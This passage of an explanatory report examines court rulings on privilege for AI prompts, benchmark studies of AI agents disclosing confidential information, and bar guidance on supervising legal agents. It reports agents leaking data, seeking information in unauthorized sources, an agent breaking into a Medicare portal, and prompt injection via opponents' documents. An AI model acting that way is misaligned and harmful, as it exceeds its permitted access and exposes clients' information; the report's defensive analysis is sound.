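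In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell gave a fuller analysis. Archie Morgan, also suing a former employer without a lawyer, had apparently put some of the company's confidential documents into an AI system. Dominguez Braswell accepted that using a public chatbot discloses information to a third party, but reasoned that nearly all electronic communication does so, and that people with Gmail accounts have not given up all their privacy. In any case, an opponent was highly unlikely to obtain the conversations except by asking a court for them. Using the chatbot therefore did not waive work-product protection.

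She distinguished *Heppner* on two grounds. It was a criminal case, so the civil rule did not apply, and Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas a litigant without a lawyer is both party and advocate. These grounds explain the different results without showing that Rakoff was wrong. Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) is only partly right to argue that *Heppner* and *Warner* do not really conflict, on the basis that the first was mainly about privilege and the second about work product. Rakoff decided both issues and took a narrower view of work product than Patti did.

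This disagreement is less risky for lawyers than for their clients, and riskiest for a represented client who uses AI alone. A lawyer who uses AI to prepare a case is creating material "by counsel", which meets even Rakoff's test, and a provider that keeps the prompts secret is not an opponent.

### Other people's secrets

Morgan won on work product but lost most of the argument about the company's documents. Dominguez Braswell ordered him to name any AI tool he had used on them, because he had not shown how a product's name would reveal his strategy. She then rewrote the protective order. Neither side may put confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract does the following:

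- forbids it to store or use the inputs to train or improve its model;
- forbids it to disclose them to anyone else, except where the service cannot work otherwise, and then only to someone bound by equally strict terms;
- lets the user have the information deleted on request.

The party must also keep written proof of these terms. Morgan had proposed allowing any "secure, closed-circuit" tool, but the judge said this mainly addressed intruders, while the distinctive risk came from the provider. She admitted that her order would rule out most cheap or free AI tools and put people without lawyers at a disadvantage. Morgan could still use those tools for work that did not involve confidential information.

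The two halves of the order are consistent because a litigant may take chances with his own notes, but the company had handed over its personnel files under a court process and had never agreed to Morgan's choice of chatbot. A client's consent would not have solved this problem either, a point the Maryland law firm that sued over Indian document review made in 2008.

Another federal court went further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*. It barred the use of "open-loop" AI on any discovery material in the case, confidential or not, according to Smith's *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (2026). The term roughly means public tools that may retain or reuse what people enter. Smith wrote for Everlaw, which sells software for reviewing discovery material, but Bloomberg Government's *Tips for Drafting Protective Orders for AI & Discovery* (2026) also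 offers the two decisions as guides for lawyers drafting their own orders.

### Later rulings

Two state courts followed *Warner* and *Morgan* in June 2026. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court privately read an executive's ChatGPT conversations about a lawsuit and ruled that they were work product. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) explains that he ruled in a minute entry, a short note that offers other courts less reasoning than a full opinion would. The entry did not mention attorney-client privilege. ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* adds that the entry left open whether what the executive typed into ChatGPT had violated the protective order.

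The next day, in *Assini v. Hayward*, New York judge Rhonda Fischer blocked a subpoena for the entire ChatGPT account of a litigant who had no lawyer. According to Jones Walker, Fischer held that talking to an AI tool neither gives up confidentiality nor waives work-product protection. Her holding on confidentiality contradicts Rakoff more directly than *Warner* did.

These decisions don't keep all chatbot conversations private. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes an August 2026 *Washington Post* report on "a growing number of Americans" whose private conversations with chatbots had become public in court. Work-product protection covers only what someone prepares for litigation, so it would not help a person who asked a chatbot about a contract before any dispute arose.

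A British tribunal has taken a stricter view than any of the American judges. In a 2026 decision about lawyers' misuse of AI, the immigration chamber of the Upper Tribunal said that uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, which breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. It accepted that lawyers could use closed tools without that risk. English lawyers would be unwise to ignore the remark on waiver, but it may not bind later courts, because the tribunal was dealing with professional conduct and did not have to rule on a disputed claim of privilege. The remark is also technically inaccurate, because other people cannot look up a conversation in someone's private account.

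### What is settled for chatbots, and what is not

Lawyers' right to use chatbots is no longer seriously disputed. A lawyer must find out what a provider does with prompts before entering client information, and needs the client's informed consent to use a tool that might repeat that information to others. AI became acceptable mainly because contracts barred providers from training on client information, which was what worried the committees most. The standard of reasonable care then covered the remaining risk, much as it does for cloud storage.

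Committees have not settled whether an inexpensive consumer subscription with training turned off is good enough for ordinary client files. Leben sensibly argues that it should be, but a lawyer who relies on that argument today has only a law professor's opinion for support. Committees also have not agreed on whether lawyers should tell clients about a well-protected tool, as Washington's treatment of Lola shows.

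According to The National Law Review, the most important undecided privilege case is that of a represented client who uses an enterprise tool at the lawyer's direction. Such a client would have good answers to all three of Rakoff's objections, because the lawyer chose the tool, the contract keeps the conversation secret, and the purpose is to get the lawyer's advice. The main danger is that a judge who reads privilege narrowly might decide that the AI, like the public-relations consultant, was an outsider whose help the lawyer did not need. A lawyer working alone with an enterprise tool is safer, because the provider looks much like the document-review companies that lawyers have used for years.

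Litigants can reduce the uncertainty in advance. Since December 2025, amended federal rules have required parties to discuss privilege issues early in a case. Security Boulevard advises them to ask at that point for a protective order on AI and a Rule 502 order that covers AI-assisted review. A lawyer advising on a merger has no judge to ask for such orders and must rely on the contract with the provider.

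## What AI agents do with client information

A lawyer who uses a chatbot normally reads the answer before anyone outside the firm sees it. An agent can search the firm's files, write an email and send it without the lawyer reading it. So even if the provider fully complies with its contract, the agent may send a client's information to the wrong person.

### One task, step by step

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites preparing discovery responses as an example of what agents can do. Suppose a company dismisses a sales manager, who then sues. The manager's lawyer asks for documents about the dismissal. The company's lawyer tells an agent to find them, draft the responses, send the draft to the company for approval, and then send the final version to the other side.

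The agent reads the requests and then searches for the documents. The State Bar of California lists the systems a firm might connect to an agent: email, messaging, document management, knowledge bases, client files and calendars. For the manager's case, the agent needs only a small part of the information it can access.

Telling the agent to use only what it needs does not fully solve the problem, because the agent can still open everything else. *GapLeak* (2026) found that agents missing a piece of information looked for it in sources they were not authorized to use. In the manager's case, if the personnel file did not give the date of a warning, the agent might find it in the lawyer's private interview notes. Instructions to stay within the task only partly reduced disclosure in the tests, and the agents completed fewer tasks.

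Reading also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which someone places text in the material an AI system reads and the system treats it as an instruction. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), which is mainly about financial agents, points out that legal agents are harder to protect from this than trading agents. In litigation, the opponent writes part of what the agent reads, including briefs, draft contracts and the documents produced in discovery. A lawyer who planted an instruction would risk their license, but an opposing party or a witness might do it without the lawyer knowing.

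**Remembering.** Many agents keep notes so they don't have to start from scratch each time. If an agent uses the same notes for several clients, it may put one client's settlement terms in another client's draft. The same can happen when it drafts from a firm's bank of past documents. The ABA's 2024 opinion raised this risk for tools that learn from what users enter. Shared memory creates the risk even without training, so a contract that forbids training does not remove it.

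**Calling tools.** The agent may use an outside service to translate a letter or check a citation, and it writes the request itself. To get one German paragraph translated, it might send the whole email thread, including the lawyer's comments. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that permission to read something does not include permission to pass it to a third party's tool. The lawyer may have checked the agent's provider carefully without knowing that the translation service was involved.

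**Sending.** The agent now has to write to two recipients with opposite interests. Its covering note to the company should explain which documents are damaging, but sending that note to the manager's lawyer would reveal the company's view of its own case. The agent could make this mistake even if it had read only the right files and nobody had attacked it. A court might restore the privilege under Rule 502, but the manager's lawyer would already have read the note.

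**Logging.** The firm, the provider or both may keep a log of the agent's searches, the documents it opened and the text it sent to tools. The log can reveal more than the agent's responses, because it may include privileged documents that the agent read and correctly left out of them. As with chatbots, the provider's staff may be able to read the log, and a court may order the provider to preserve it. But the log may also be the only way to find out what the agent sent and to whom, so a firm that negotiates zero retention with its provider needs to keep its own.

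### How often agents disclose too much

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025), an early test using simulated tasks, found that web agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude were prone to using sensitive information the tasks did not require. Later tests have found the same problem in much newer models.

Most of the later tests rely on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which a disclosure is appropriate if it suits the setting where someone originally shared the information. Lawyers must think in much the same way, since a memo that is proper to send to the client may be disastrous to send to the opponent. A test gives the agent a task, a recipient, and a set of information, only some of which it should share.

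*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated office work with nine models, the newest of which was GPT-5. The agents disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, depending on the model. They generally did so less often when dealing with people outside the company. GPT-5, for example, disclosed sensitive information in 16.7% of external cases but in 36% of cases where an employee reported to a superior. That is mildly reassuring for lawyers, whose worst mistakes usually involve outsiders. But the agents still made errors a litigator would dread, such as revealing a party's walk-away price during a negotiation.

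DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest failure rate in that test, but it also conveyed only about half of the information it was supposed to share. This makes its low failure rate less impressive, because an agent that shares less will naturally leak less.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) deals with this problem by also reporting how often agents leaked information in the tasks they attempted. The study gave 15 agents access to personal messages, calendars and to-do lists, and tested them on 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague a status update. On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate, 13.7%, and refused almost no requests. GPT-5.4 was next at 18.8%, but it refused 41.9% of the requests and leaked information in 32.4% of those it attempted.

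These figures came from agents that received the information as text and wrote a single reply. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to operate the applications itself, it leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced anything. That sample is too small to give a precise rate, but it suggests that a good score on the simpler test may not carry over to real software. In another run of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a colleague.

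### The newest models

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models, released between February and September 2026, though newer versions of several have since appeared. Each agent attempted 936 tasks five times each, using simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Google Docs and Slack. The table shows eight of the 12 agents. The software in the first column connects the model to its tools.

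| Agent software | Model | Tasks with a leak on the first run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-6 Astra | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 5 | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-6 Astra | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 96.4% |
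| OpenClaw | Kimi K3 | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All 12 agents completed more than 93% of the tasks, so a firm could not have identified the ones that leaked most often by checking whether the work got done. Knowing which model an agent used would not have been enough either, because Claude Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of tasks in one program and 43.6% in another. A lawyer has to test the specific product to know how it behaves.

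These percentages do not measure how often agents leak in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks that had already led another agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, to disclose something it should not have. They also worded the instructions to encourage over-sharing without asking for it. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks the agent to email a hiring manager about the candidates, "using the source wording" where it affects a candidate's standing. An agent running GPT-6 Astra included a note about an applicant's 2017 criminal record, which the manager had no right to see, though a hurried human assistant might well have read the instruction the same way.

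The type of information leaked matters more to lawyers than the overall leak rate. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details and 29.4% of the Social Security numbers they were supposed to protect, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. They were best at protecting information that looks secret in any context, but much of what a lawyer must keep confidential looks ordinary. For example, a hotel booking in a particular city may reveal a merger to anyone who knows which company has its headquarters there.

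### Messages between agents

An agent may also divide the work among several other agents. In the manager's case, one might search the files, another screen for privilege and a third write the responses. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 scenarios in health care, finance, law and corporate work, looking for sensitive information that the task did not require.

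When agents divided the work, 27.2% of final outputs contained such information, compared with 43.2% when one agent did everything. But the messages between agents contained it in 68.8% of cases, and their shared memory in 46.7%. Someone who checked only the final output would have missed most of these disclosures.

For a law firm, "leak" is too strong a word for some of these cases. If every agent runs on the same provider's system and works only on the manager's case, a message between them that contains too much information exposes it to no one new outside the firm. It becomes a confidentiality problem if one of the agents belongs to another company or works on other clients' matters, or if the messages are stored in a log that more people can read. The models were also about two years old by the end of 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But the risk from internal messages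 does not depend on the model's age, because it comes from how the system passes work between agents.

### Do instructions help?

The evidence conflicts. Goel and Gurevych tested three short sets of instructions on three models. One told the agent to name the recipient and consider what that person should receive before writing. Among the tasks the agents attempted, the average leak rate fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%, and the agents included more of the information they were supposed to share. A separate AI filter that removed sensitive material from finished drafts did much worse, because it had no information about the task and deleted necessary material too.

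*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a series of about six requests while new emails and calendar entries arrived. A basic privacy instruction changed the share of requests completed without a leak by at most 3.2 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it. The different wording may explain part of the gap. The setting probably matters too, since it is easier to think about the recipient when writing one message than when handling a week's correspondence, and working on a lawsuit is more like handling a week's correspondence.

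In an early trial by Staab and colleagues, for example, an agent was asked to schedule a meeting at which an employee would lose their job. The agent told that employee about a covert investigation and a plan to cut off their computer access. Across 240 requests, the researchers found 87 privacy failures, 67 of them in requests the agent otherwise completed successfully.

None of these studies tested a commercial legal AI product. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) comes closer to legal work, with a simulated law practice of 195 invented case files where researchers can test whether an attacker could make an agent reveal privileged material. A specialized product might do better than a general agent because its designers can restrict its access to one matter, but a firm can't tell from the published tests whether it does.

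### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on June 19, before the break-in, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts released to Australia's parliament.

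The government did not find out for nearly three months:

- **June 19:** The agent breaches the portal.
- **By August 12:** OpenAI's security staff document the breach after reviewing billions of past agent runs.
- **September 10:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. This is 83 days after the breach.
- **September 11:** Services Australia's staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox.
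- **September 15:** They confirm that the weakness in the portal is real.

The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records or personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the unauthorized access and acknowledged that it should have responded better.

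This is weak evidence about the agents that law firms buy. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model was for internal use only, was still in training and lacked the safeguards of the company's public products. The agent also took information from someone else's system, whereas law firms worry mostly about their own information getting out.

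But a lawyer should be concerned that an agent with an ordinary research task broke in somewhere else when it couldn't get the data in one place. *GapLeak* found a milder version of this in its tests. The delay in reporting the break-in is a greater concern. About eight weeks passed before OpenAI's staff documented what their own agent had done, and another four before they told the agency. New York's 2010 cloud opinion requires lawyers to investigate a provider's breach and warn clients, but they can't do either until someone reports it. An opponent who had received a privileged memo could have used it to settle the case during those three months.

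### A worked example

Even a low error rate can matter when an agent takes many actions. The following figures are illustrative and assume an error rate far below the benchmark rates, which came from tasks designed to provoke errors.

Suppose an agent takes 50 outward actions in each task, such as sending an email or passing text to an outside tool. One action in 1,000 wrongly discloses client information. Over 100 tasks the agent takes 5,000 actions, so the firm should expect five wrongful disclosures. The chance of at least one is:

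1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

Now suppose someone reviews every action before it takes effect and catches nine in ten of the wrongful disclosures. The rate falls to one in 10,000, and the expected number falls to 0.5. The chance of at least one is still:

1 − 0.9999^5,000 ≈ 39%

The review is clearly worthwhile, but at two minutes an action it would take about 167 hours, which may cancel much of the time the agent saved. A reviewer who works faster will probably catch fewer than nine in ten.

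Both percentages assume that errors are independent, meaning that one disclosure makes another neither more nor less likely. This may be roughly right for a varied series of requests with no attacker. In tests by Staab and colleagues, agents handled between 68.1% and 89.5% of individual requests without a leak, depending on the model. If errors were independent, a series of six requests would have no leaks about 10% of the time at the lower rate and 51% at the higher one. The actual range was 13.0% to 52.9%.

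The assumption fails when an agent repeats the same task. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked on 32.5% of tasks in the first run of the *AgentCIScope* test. If every task had been equally risky and every run independent, it would have leaked at least once in five runs on about 86% of tasks. The actual figure was 46.0%, because the agent tended to fail on the same tasks repeatedly. A firm that uses an agent for one kind of filing may therefore have almost no leaks, or the same leak in every case.

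Prompt injection breaks the assumption more seriously, because one hostile document can affect every task in which the agent reads it. Suppose such a document has a 5% chance of getting into the firm's bank of past work, where it would cause one wrongful disclosure in each of the 100 tasks. The expected number of disclosures is still five, but the firm now has a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of 100, so it could learn very little about the risk from months without a problem.

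The reviewer's success rate may also fall during an attack. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes attacks that change the context so that the harmful action looks appropriate to the model. A message that looks appropriate to the agent may also look appropriate to a tired reviewer. The attacks may keep working on better models, as the title suggests, so a firm can't count on the next model to solve the problem.

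### Would a hurried person do better?

People leak client information too, as the Wells Fargo release and Harleysville's unprotected Box folder showed. A well-designed agent might have prevented both mistakes with a simple check before sharing anything.

An agent can make such checks before every message, however late in the day. The best evidence for this view is Goel and Gurevych's finding that a few sentences of instruction removed about two-thirds of the leaks among attempted tasks. Firms have told their staff to check the recipient for as long as they have had email, and people still forget. Repeating the instruction to an agent takes almost no effort.

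We don't know whether agents leak less than people do. None of the benchmarks had lawyers or paralegals do the same tasks under the same time pressure, so there is no human error rate to compare with the agents' rates. We can't calculate one from known accidents either, because many mistakes never come to light and we would also need the number of files people sent correctly.

Some of what the benchmarks count as leaks would seem harmless to a sensible person, but not nearly enough to explain leak rates of 30% or more. Guo and colleagues had a person check 157 items that their test treated as protected, and the person agreed on 94.3% of them. One disagreement was over whether hotel staff should know a guest's preferences, which might help them give better service.

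Even with a lower error rate, an agent could make more wrongful disclosures than the person it replaces, because it may send far more messages. If it makes half as many mistakes per message but sends four times as many messages, it will make twice as many wrongful disclosures. To compare the two fairly, a firm could have the same reviewer score a sample of its staff's past messages and a sample of the agent's, without knowing which were which, and then multiply each error rate by the number of messages sent.

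## What bar regulators and law firms now require of AI agents

State bars began issuing guidance on agents in 2026, while it was still unclear whether agents leak more confidential information than people do. The bars broadly agree that a lawyer may use an agent and that a person should approve at least its most important actions. They differ on how many actions need approval, which largely determines how much time an agent can save.

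### California, Oregon and Alabama

California's guidance is the most detailed. After the state's Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider agents, the Bar's ethics committee reconvened its AI working group, which included outside experts. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) told the Bar's trustees in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* that the group had watched live demonstrations of agents. The ABA's committee was less thorough in 1999, when it relied on law journals for its description of how email works.

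The other two documents are formal ethics opinions: the Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) and the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026).

| State | Legal weight | Lawyers may | Lawyers may not, or should not | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | State Bar guidance | Use agents, with more supervision for those that have more access and autonomy | Let an agent send client information outside the firm, file documents or give legal advice without human review | Which safeguards are "appropriate" |
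| Oregon | Ethics opinion | Use chatbots and agents to deal with prospective clients | Let them mislead people or give legal advice | Whether to approve an agent's actions beforehand, which is "prudent" |
| Alabama | Ethics opinion, presented as best practices | Use agents on client matters within written limits | Let an agent act without a documented human check, or delegate legal judgment or negotiation to it | How to design the check and how often to audit the agent |

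None of the three amends a conduct rule. A lawyer who departs from them has not necessarily broken the rules, but would have to show that other precautions were reasonable.

Under California's guidance, a lawyer must take more care the more an agent can open and the more it can do alone. A chatbot that receives only the paragraph a lawyer pastes in needs less care than an agent with permanent access to the firm's email. The lawyer must limit that access, monitor the agent, and reassess it periodically, including when the firm gives it a new kind of task. That makes sense because in the tests the same model leaked at quite different rates in different programs.

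The State Bar of California is strictest about information leaving the firm. A lawyer must not let an agent send client information outside the firm on its own, whether in a message, a filing or a data transfer, "without appropriate safeguards and human review". This plainly covers an email to the opponent. Read literally, it also covers a paragraph that the agent sends to an outside translation service, a transfer that a lawyer who checks only the finished letter would never see. The Bar left open whether the lawyer must review each of these requests or may approve the service once.

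Another passage makes lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". The committee probably used "outputs" to mean work that the lawyer relies on. The same part of the guidance refers to "outputs used in providing legal services", and no firm could review and approve every search result and internal note.

The Alabama State Bar would require approval for more of what an agent does. Its opinion describes an agent that notices a new file, drafts a discovery response, emails it to the client, puts the deadline in the calendar and updates the firm's records, all without a lawyer. The bar tells lawyers not to use agents on client matters without a "documented human review checkpoint before any action". That would cover the calendar entry as well as the email. There is good reason to check the entry, since a wrong deadline can lose a case, but that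 has little to do with confidentiality.

The Alabama State Bar also tells firms to define in writing which tasks an agent may perform autonomously. This is hard to reconcile with requiring a human check before *any* action, unless a lawyer may approve a group of routine actions together. The opinion does not resolve the point. Lawyers have some room to interpret it sensibly, because the bar insists that AI creates no new ethical duties. The National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) reads the opinion the same way.

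The opinion also reprints ten "commandments" for legal agents, which Steven Cordero published on the law firm Akerman's website in December 2025. One is that an agent should accept prompts only from the attorney. As an instruction to the agent, this would do little against prompt injection, which succeeds when the agent can't tell planted text from the attorney's prompts. Another is that an agent should not open nonpublic information unless the attorney expressly directs it to. That is more useful, because a firm can enforce it by denying the agent access to the files. Cordero accepts that building values into an agent will not be enough.

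### Agents that talk to prospective clients

Oregon's opinion is narrower and concerns chatbots and agents that answer inquiries from the public, usually on a firm's website. An agent meant to sign up a client might create one agent to collect the person's details, a second to draft an engagement letter and a third to enter the details in the firm's records. If one of them sends the letter without telling the lawyer, the recipient may reasonably believe the firm has agreed to represent them. In Oregon, that belief can be enough to create a lawyer-client relationship.

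A lawyer must keep confidential what a prospective client tells the agent, even if the firm never takes the case. Some of that information may bar the firm from representing the other side, so an agent that asks too many questions could make the firm lose an existing client. The Oregon State Bar tells lawyers to promptly add prospective clients to the system they use to check for conflicts of interest.

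Lawyers must also investigate the companies behind the product. An intake service may run on another business's software or connect to several outside programs, so a prospective client's account of a dispute may reach companies that the seller's privacy policy does not mention. This part of the opinion applies most widely, because the same is true of any agent that calls outside tools.

An intake agent replies within seconds, so nobody can approve each reply beforehand. The Oregon State Bar relies on review soon afterwards. It suggests that the system automatically notify a lawyer of each conversation, and it lets trained staff check whether the conversation has created any duties. It calls lawyer approval "prudent" for actions the agent takes on its own, such as sending a letter or an email. This is weaker than California's "must not", though a lawyer whose agent sent an unauthorized engagement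 letter would have trouble justifying the lack of approval.

### New York, Florida and beyond

The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on October 31. The document covers agents in Guideline 9E, "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act", separately from nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems, which are in Guideline 9D. Guideline 9E takes up about a page at most, but the commentary on supervision is about a dozen pages long.

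*Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (Katz, 2026) reports that one of the association's stated aims is to "ensure that legal decisions are in human hands". The guidelines do not amend New York's conduct rules, according to *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (Captain Compliance, 2026). They have less formal force than a rule, but they show New York lawyers how their bar association expects them to apply the existing rules to agents.

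Under Florida's proposed opinion, an agent should never take a deposition, negotiate a claim or do anything else that calls for the lawyer's own judgment, Robert reports. Lawyers should tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program and when an agent is recording their conversations with the lawyer. They should also warn clients that what they type into an outside company's AI may not be privileged, which was the problem in *Heppner*.

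In the drafters' example of how a harmless request can expand, a lawyer asks an agent with broad access to manage a calendar, and it assigns other agents to read the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people invited and propose agendas. The lawyer may have thought this was a scheduling task, but the agents now have the contents of privileged meetings and are writing to outsiders. A ban on taking depositions would not prevent that, so the drafters' warning about broad access may matter more in practice than their list of forbidden tasks.

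The Florida Bar's ethics review committee is due to vote on the proposal in the second week of December 2026. If the committee approves it, the bar's governors would probably take a final vote in the spring.

The Israel Bar's national ethics committee issued similar guidance in September. According to *אסור לתת לסוכני AI לנהל לכם את התיק* ("You must not let AI agents run your case") (דוברוביצקי, 2026), lawyers may use AI as a working tool but may not hand over legal decisions, independent advice or the handling of confidential information without close human supervision. In Britain, the Upper Tribunal's remarks on confidentiality concerned uploading documents to open tools, so they do not settle what a lawyer must do when a closed system can send email.

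A New York City Bar Association committee wants a national framework for AI built into the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. Until such a framework exists, lawyers in states without guidance on agents have to work from general opinions such as the ABA's Opinion 512, which focused mainly on tools that learn from what users enter.

### Supervising the agent or its provider

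The bars agree that lawyers must supervise agents but disagree about which rule requires it. Alabama calls AI "best understood ethically as a non-lawyer assistant" and applies Rule 5.3, as it would to a paralegal. Oregon also uses Rule 5.3, but mostly to require supervision of the company that supplies the agent. *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake*, on the Washington State Bar Association's NWSidebar blog, concludes that Oregon does not treat the agent itself as an assistant, which is mostly right, though the Oregon opinion's advice to approve an agent's actions also rests on Rule 5.3.

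California relies on a different rule. A footnote to its guidance explains that "the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents".

Whether a firm has met its duty could depend on which rule applies. Suppose a firm investigates a provider thoroughly and signs a good contract, but then lets the agent email an opponent without review. If the firm only had to supervise the provider, it could argue that it did so. If the agent counts as an assistant, the firm has failed to supervise it. Under California's approach, the lawyer must understand what the agent can open, when it can act without a prompt and how it tends to fail.

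California's approach fits agents best. A lawyer can't check an agent's references or deter it with the threat of dismissal, but can find out what it is able to read and send. The choice of approach may matter little in practice as long as other provisions, like California's on outward transmission, deal with the agent's actions directly.

### California's unfinished amendments

California's proposed amendments would give this guidance more authority by adding to the official comments on six rules. These rules cover competence, communication with clients, confidentiality, candor to courts, and the supervision of lawyers and of nonlawyers. Their text would stay the same. The second comment period closed in August 2026, and the changes cannot take effect unless the state Supreme Court adopts them. Mohebbi and Brewer acknowledged that the rules themselves may eventually need to change.

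In *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, Stephens questions whether the proposed standards adequately cover systems that perform complex legal work with little oversight. Stephens works for Steno, which sells services to litigators, and so has a commercial interest in how lawyers use technology. But the criticism has some merit, because the draft comment on supervising nonlawyers is about how human assistants use AI and does not fit an agent that starts a task without being asked.

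California's guidance fills much of this gap because it deals with agents at length, but lawyers can ignore it more easily than an official comment. If the Supreme Court wants lawyers to treat the limit on outward transmission as part of the duty of confidentiality, the clearest course would be to state that limit in the comment on Rule 1.6.

### What firms, clients and insurers ask for

Some large firms are building their own agents. In April 2025, A&O Shearman announced that it was developing agents with Harvey for antitrust filings, cybersecurity, fund formation and loan review. The announcement shows that a leading firm considered agents suitable for complex work, but not how often agents handle client matters across the profession or what firms allow them to send.

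Corporate clients can set stricter terms than bar regulators. California's guidance tells lawyers to follow any client instructions that restrict AI, so a client's guidelines can prevent a firm from using an agent that the ethics rules would allow. The National Law Review advises in-house legal departments to build documented human review into autonomous systems and to audit what internal data those systems can reach on their own. A legal department that follows this advice will probably ask its outside lawyers for the same controls.

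Malpractice insurers still mostly ask about AI in general. ALPS, which insures many small firms, has been adding questions about AI governance to its renewal applications, so a firm may need a written policy to answer them. Attorneys Insurance Mutual of the South has endorsed Opinion 512 as the standard for the Alabama lawyers it insures. Oregon's Professional Liability Fund, which provides mandatory basic coverage for lawyers in private practice there, advises them to use only closed AI systems.

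A closed system can keep a provider from training on the client's information, but it doesn't stop an agent from emailing that information to the opponent. If insurers want to price the risk of agents, they will have to ask what the agents can send and who approves it. Those questions could influence firms more than an advisory opinion does, because a firm that describes its controls inaccurately could lose its coverage.

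### How the limits work in a single case

Four technical limits recur in the guidance: restricted access, approval before sending, logs, and a ban on training. Each prevents a different kind of mistake. The company's lawyer in the dismissed sales manager's lawsuit might apply them as follows.

*Access.* The firm gives the agent a login that opens only the files for this case. If the agent's memory is also separate for each case, it can't put another client's settlement terms in the draft. Oregon's advice on keeping different clients' information apart serves the same purpose. But the lawyer's private interview notes are also part of this case, so the agent could still quote them to the manager's lawyer. The firm needs a second barrier within the case, such as a folder for the notes that the agent can't open when it writes to the other side.

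The agent can draft emails but can't send them until the lawyer approves. The lawyer should see the recipient's full address, the attachments and the text together, so that a covering note meant for the company doesn't go to the manager's lawyer. The lawyer also has to approve anything the agent sends to outside tools. Otherwise, the agent could send the notes to a translation service while the lawyer was checking the email.

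Alabama tells firms to audit their agents' logs regularly and to ask providers what audit trails their products include. Although a log can't prevent the first mistaken disclosure, it can help a firm prevent later ones. For example, if the log shows that the agent has opened the interview notes in every task for a month, the firm can block its access to that folder. The log also helps the firm decide what to tell a client after a leak. The firm has to protect the log as carefully as the files.

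The contract forbids the provider from training on the company's documents. This addresses the main worry about chatbots, but it has no effect on whom the agent sends information to.

Software can enforce the first two limits regardless of what the agent has read. If an opponent's document contains a hidden instruction to forward the interview notes, an agent without access to the notes can't obey. Telling the agent to be careful doesn't guarantee this, and tests have produced conflicting results on how much it helps. A firm with little time to spend on agents should therefore start with permissions.

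### Does human review remove the benefit?

Checking all 5,000 outward actions in the earlier worked example would take about 167 hours at two minutes each. Critics of mandatory review conclude that a firm following Alabama's wording literally might as well do the work itself.

They also doubt that people will check properly. A lawyer who has approved 200 correct emails is likely to read the next one less carefully, and the firm's records will look the same whether the lawyer studied it or just clicked "approve". The Wells Fargo release, in which the lawyer reviewed only the documents the software displayed, shows that a review can fail even without an agent. Lawyers' record of taking precautions with cloud storage is also discouraging.

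One proposed alternative is for the lawyer to concentrate on deciding, before the agent starts, what it may open, whom it may contact and when it must stop. LawSnap (2026), which compiles legal news, calls this approach "human-at-the-helm" and reports that commentators increasingly prefer it to inspecting results afterwards. It saves time, and the limits still apply when no lawyer is watching. But it protects the client only against mistakes that the lawyer anticipated. For example, a rule that allows email to the manager's lawyer would let the agent send a frank assessment of the company's case as well as a proper discovery response.

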